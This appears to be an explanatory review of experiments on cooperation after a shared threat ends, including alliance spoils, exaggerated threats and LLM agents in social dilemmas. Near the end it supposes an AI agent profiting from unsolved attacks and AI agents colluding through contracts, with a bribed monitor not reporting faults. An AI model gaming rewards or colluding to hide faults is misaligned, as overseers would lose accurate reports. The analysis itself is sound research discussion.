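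Other experiments suggest that cooperative habits can carry over into a new game. *Shadow of conflict* (Gross, De Dreu and Reddmann, 2022) reviews several of them. In one, people who had coordinated well in a game that depended on the weakest contribution were more cooperative in a later prisoner's dilemma. This resembles what happens when a threat ends and a stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The review also describes evidence that teams move from cooperation to competition more easily than the reverse.

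### Dividing the gains

People who defeat an opponent together often win something they then have to divide, which may not be true of people who avert a flood. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, studied how allies handle such a prize. Two allies competed with a lone opponent for 450 tokens by spending tokens of their own, which worked like buying raffle tickets. If the allies won, they could split the prize or compete for all of it in a second raffle. Either ally could almost always force the other to compete.

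Players who care only about money do better by splitting the prize than by fighting over it. In theory, each would spend 112.5 tokens on a fight and end up with 112.5 on average, compared with 225 from an equal split. Even so, 24% of winning alliances fought. That figure rose to 54.5% when the peaceful split gave one ally 70% of the prize and the other 30%, although the smaller share was 135 tokens, still more than a fight would bring in theory. Former allies who fought spent an average of 165 tokens each, which left them with about 60 each.

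Allies were more likely to choose to fight each other if they had spent more than their partner against the common opponent. The prospect of an unequal split also led each ally to spend about 17 tokens less on the joint effort.

Promises did not reduce fighting between allies. In one version, the allies announced beforehand whether they intended to split the prize, and 89% of the announcements were peaceful. But 25% of winning alliances still fought, about the same share as when nobody announced anything.

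Fighting side by side does not seem to make people gentler with each other later. *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) reports that former allies fought each other even harder than strangers did. The 2010 working paper version found no reliable difference, so it is uncertain whether alliances make people more aggressive, but neither version found any lasting solidarity. *Once the conflict is over* (Max Planck Society, 2012) concludes that allies should agree before the conflict on how to divide the winnings. Such an agreement would probably have to be binding, since announcements failed in the other experiment.

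### Allies after real wars

Of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, 12 had at least two members that later fought each other, according to *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (2021). That count doesn't show how soon they fought or whether they fought over the spoils. Interpreting it also requires a comparison with similar countries that were never allies, since neighbours may have older quarrels.

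The article's main finding is that war between former coalition partners was more likely when the balance of power between them shifted, but only if the defeated side was not too powerful. A partner that grows stronger may want to revise the settlement, and its promises not to do so become less believable. But if the defeated side could return, the partners still need each other.

The two-player game shows why a threat that might return can support cooperation in the meantime. Suppose the players know that the loss of 5 will threaten them again in the next round, which is also the last. A player who holds back now gains 1, but if the other responds by refusing to help against the threat, both end the last round with −5 instead of 1, a loss of 6 each. The prospect of that loss discourages holding back, though the other player might relent because refusing would hurt them too.

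Hostility between wartime enemies can last for years, but laboratory studies follow former partners for only minutes. These studies therefore can't show whether friendships or institutions formed during a long crisis would last longer than the cooperation among students in Valencia.

### Making a threat look worse

In *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, Barclay and Benard let people buy changes to the announced danger to see who exaggerates threats and whether they benefit from it. They put 120 people in Canada into groups of three for 20 rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be.

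In each round, a computer drew a risk between 0% and 100% that the group would fail. If it failed, everyone lost their earnings from that round and the previous one. Members could contribute to a common pool, which grew by half before they divided it equally. Each laboratory dollar contributed (worth a third of a Canadian dollar) also cut the risk by half a percentage point. Nobody saw the true risk, only a figure the computer announced. Before the announcement, each member could pay up to 10 laboratory dollars to raise or lower that figure by 5 percentage points per dollar, which didn't change the true risk.

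One member of each group had a higher rank and received 80 dollars a round, while the other two received 50. The high-ranking member lost that rank if they kept less money than the other two combined. Half the groups read that their firm might fail in an uncertain economy, and the other half read that rival firms might outcompete theirs. The two versions of the instructions differed in fewer than 6% of their words.

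As mentioned earlier, people cooperated more against rivals, contributing about 7 percentage points more of their money. In both versions, they contributed less when the danger seemed smaller, by about 14 points when they perceived a 20% risk instead of an 80% risk. Under the economic threat, people contributed about 7 points more in the round after a failure.

On average, high-ranking members made the threat look worse in all 20 rounds, and low-ranking members did so in 19. When the threat was a rival, high-ranking members spent a larger share of their money on exaggeration than the others did. When the threat was the economy, the difference was not reliable, though the evidence that the gap depends on the kind of threat is borderline. *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that high-ranking members exaggerated more even without any story about rivals.

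High-ranking members spent about $1.50 a round exaggerating the risk. This raised the announced risk by 7.5 points and brought in an estimated $1.80 in extra contributions from the other two members. Barclay and Benard call this cost-effective, but the exaggerator got back only half of those contributions, or $0.90, so any profit had to come from a lower risk of failure and a safer rank.

An invented threat can benefit the people it deceives. If both players in the original game believe they face a loss of 5 and trust each other to contribute, each ends up with 1 instead of 0. Sherif's staff relied on this when they staged the emergencies at Robbers Cave. But people who discover that one alarm was false have less reason to believe the next warning.

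Inventing an enemy is more dangerous than inventing a shortage, because the people cast as the enemy can respond. A group that hears others describe it as a threat may arm itself and become one. Barclay and Benard also cite an experiment in which people, especially those of high rank, started real conflicts with another group. Leaders can also benefit from leaving a real problem unsolved. An AI agent rewarded for every attack it repels could benefit in the same way, since it would earn less if the attacks stopped.

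### AI agents when the common goal ends

Ending a shared reward doesn't change how agents behave if they have finished training, because they keep the policies they learned. Agents that continue training with individual rewards can learn to be selfish, as agents trained only on their own rewards did in the game Clean Up.

It is unclear how quickly cooperative agents would change if the group's reward were replaced with individual rewards. Radke and colleagues kept rewards fixed, and Willis and colleagues only increased sharing, so neither experiment tested this switch.

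For language-model agents, the closest evidence about final rounds comes from one-round games. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Without any arrangement to support cooperation, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. A final round gives agents the same incentives, but these agents had no history together, so the result doesn't show whether agents that had cooperated for nine rounds would defect in the tenth.

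In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, varying the chance of another round between 70% and 90% made little difference to cooperation. All these values are above the 50% that cooperation requires, so the result does not show that the agents ignored the future. A chance of 30% or 40% would better test whether they considered it.

Ranking teammates against each other could also turn them back into rivals. When Yadav and colleagues hid what the other agents had earned, two models completed more of the company's tasks, but the change also deleted the models' notes. Softmax's game Zero Sum is closer to the alliance experiments, because the last two survivors have to fight each other. Comparing them with pairs of strangers would show whether AI agents go easier on former teammates.

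### What could outlast the challenge

One joint success is rarely enough to sustain cooperation. At Robbers Cave, the boys had a food fight after they had solved a water shortage together. A series of joint tasks gives people a practical reason to behave well between tasks, since they may soon need each other again. The staff did not measure the boys' attitudes after the boys went home, so it is unknown whether their goodwill outlasted the series.

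Parties that no longer face a common threat can also change the rules for dealing with each other. *CoopEval* compares four ways to do this. Repetition keeps the same partners together. Reputation changes the partners every round but shows each agent how its new partner has behaved. Mediation lets agents hand their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knows. Contracts let agents agree on payments that depend on what each agent does.

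In the table, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
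| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation work even in a last round, an advantage that the scores don't show. Suppose the two players agree that anyone who holds back while the other contributes must pay the contributor 1.5. The one who holds back then gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the contributor gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. Contributing now brings a player 1 instead of 0.5 if the other contributes, and 0.5 instead of 0 if the other holds back. It is the better choice in both cases, even with no future rounds.

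A mediator can achieve the same result by promising to contribute for both players if both delegate to it and to hold back for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never leaves a player worse off than holding back.

The agents had to write and vote on the contracts and mediation plans themselves. One good proposal was often enough, and agents usually accepted the winning contract. GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why mediation scored lower than contracts until selection made these models rarer.

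Reputation did worst, although in theory it can also support cooperation. Agents were even less cooperative with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that long histories may be hard to interpret, and that the agents had no agreed norm for judging them. It also cautions that the study tested only one or two versions of each arrangement, so a better reputation system might do well.

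A full record of the past can also hinder cooperation between former enemies. Gross and colleagues had two members of each four-person group attack the other two in a game, and then let all four contribute to a common pool and punish each other. The earlier conflict did not significantly reduce contributions, but people did not respond to punishment from former attackers, so the groups earned less. When the researchers gave everyone new labels that hid who had attacked, cooperation rose and this problem disappeared. A reputation system for former rivals might therefore work better if it recorded only what they had done since the conflict ended.

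*CoopEval* kept each arrangement in place throughout, and its agents had not first worked together against a threat. It therefore shows which rules could replace a threat as a reason to cooperate, but not whether agents would adopt them in time. Contracts also need someone to enforce the payments, and countries often lack such an enforcer after a war. If AI agents can enforce contracts among themselves, they can also use them to collude. For example, a monitor that had agreed to pay its teammates for every fault it reported would have a strong reason not to report faults.
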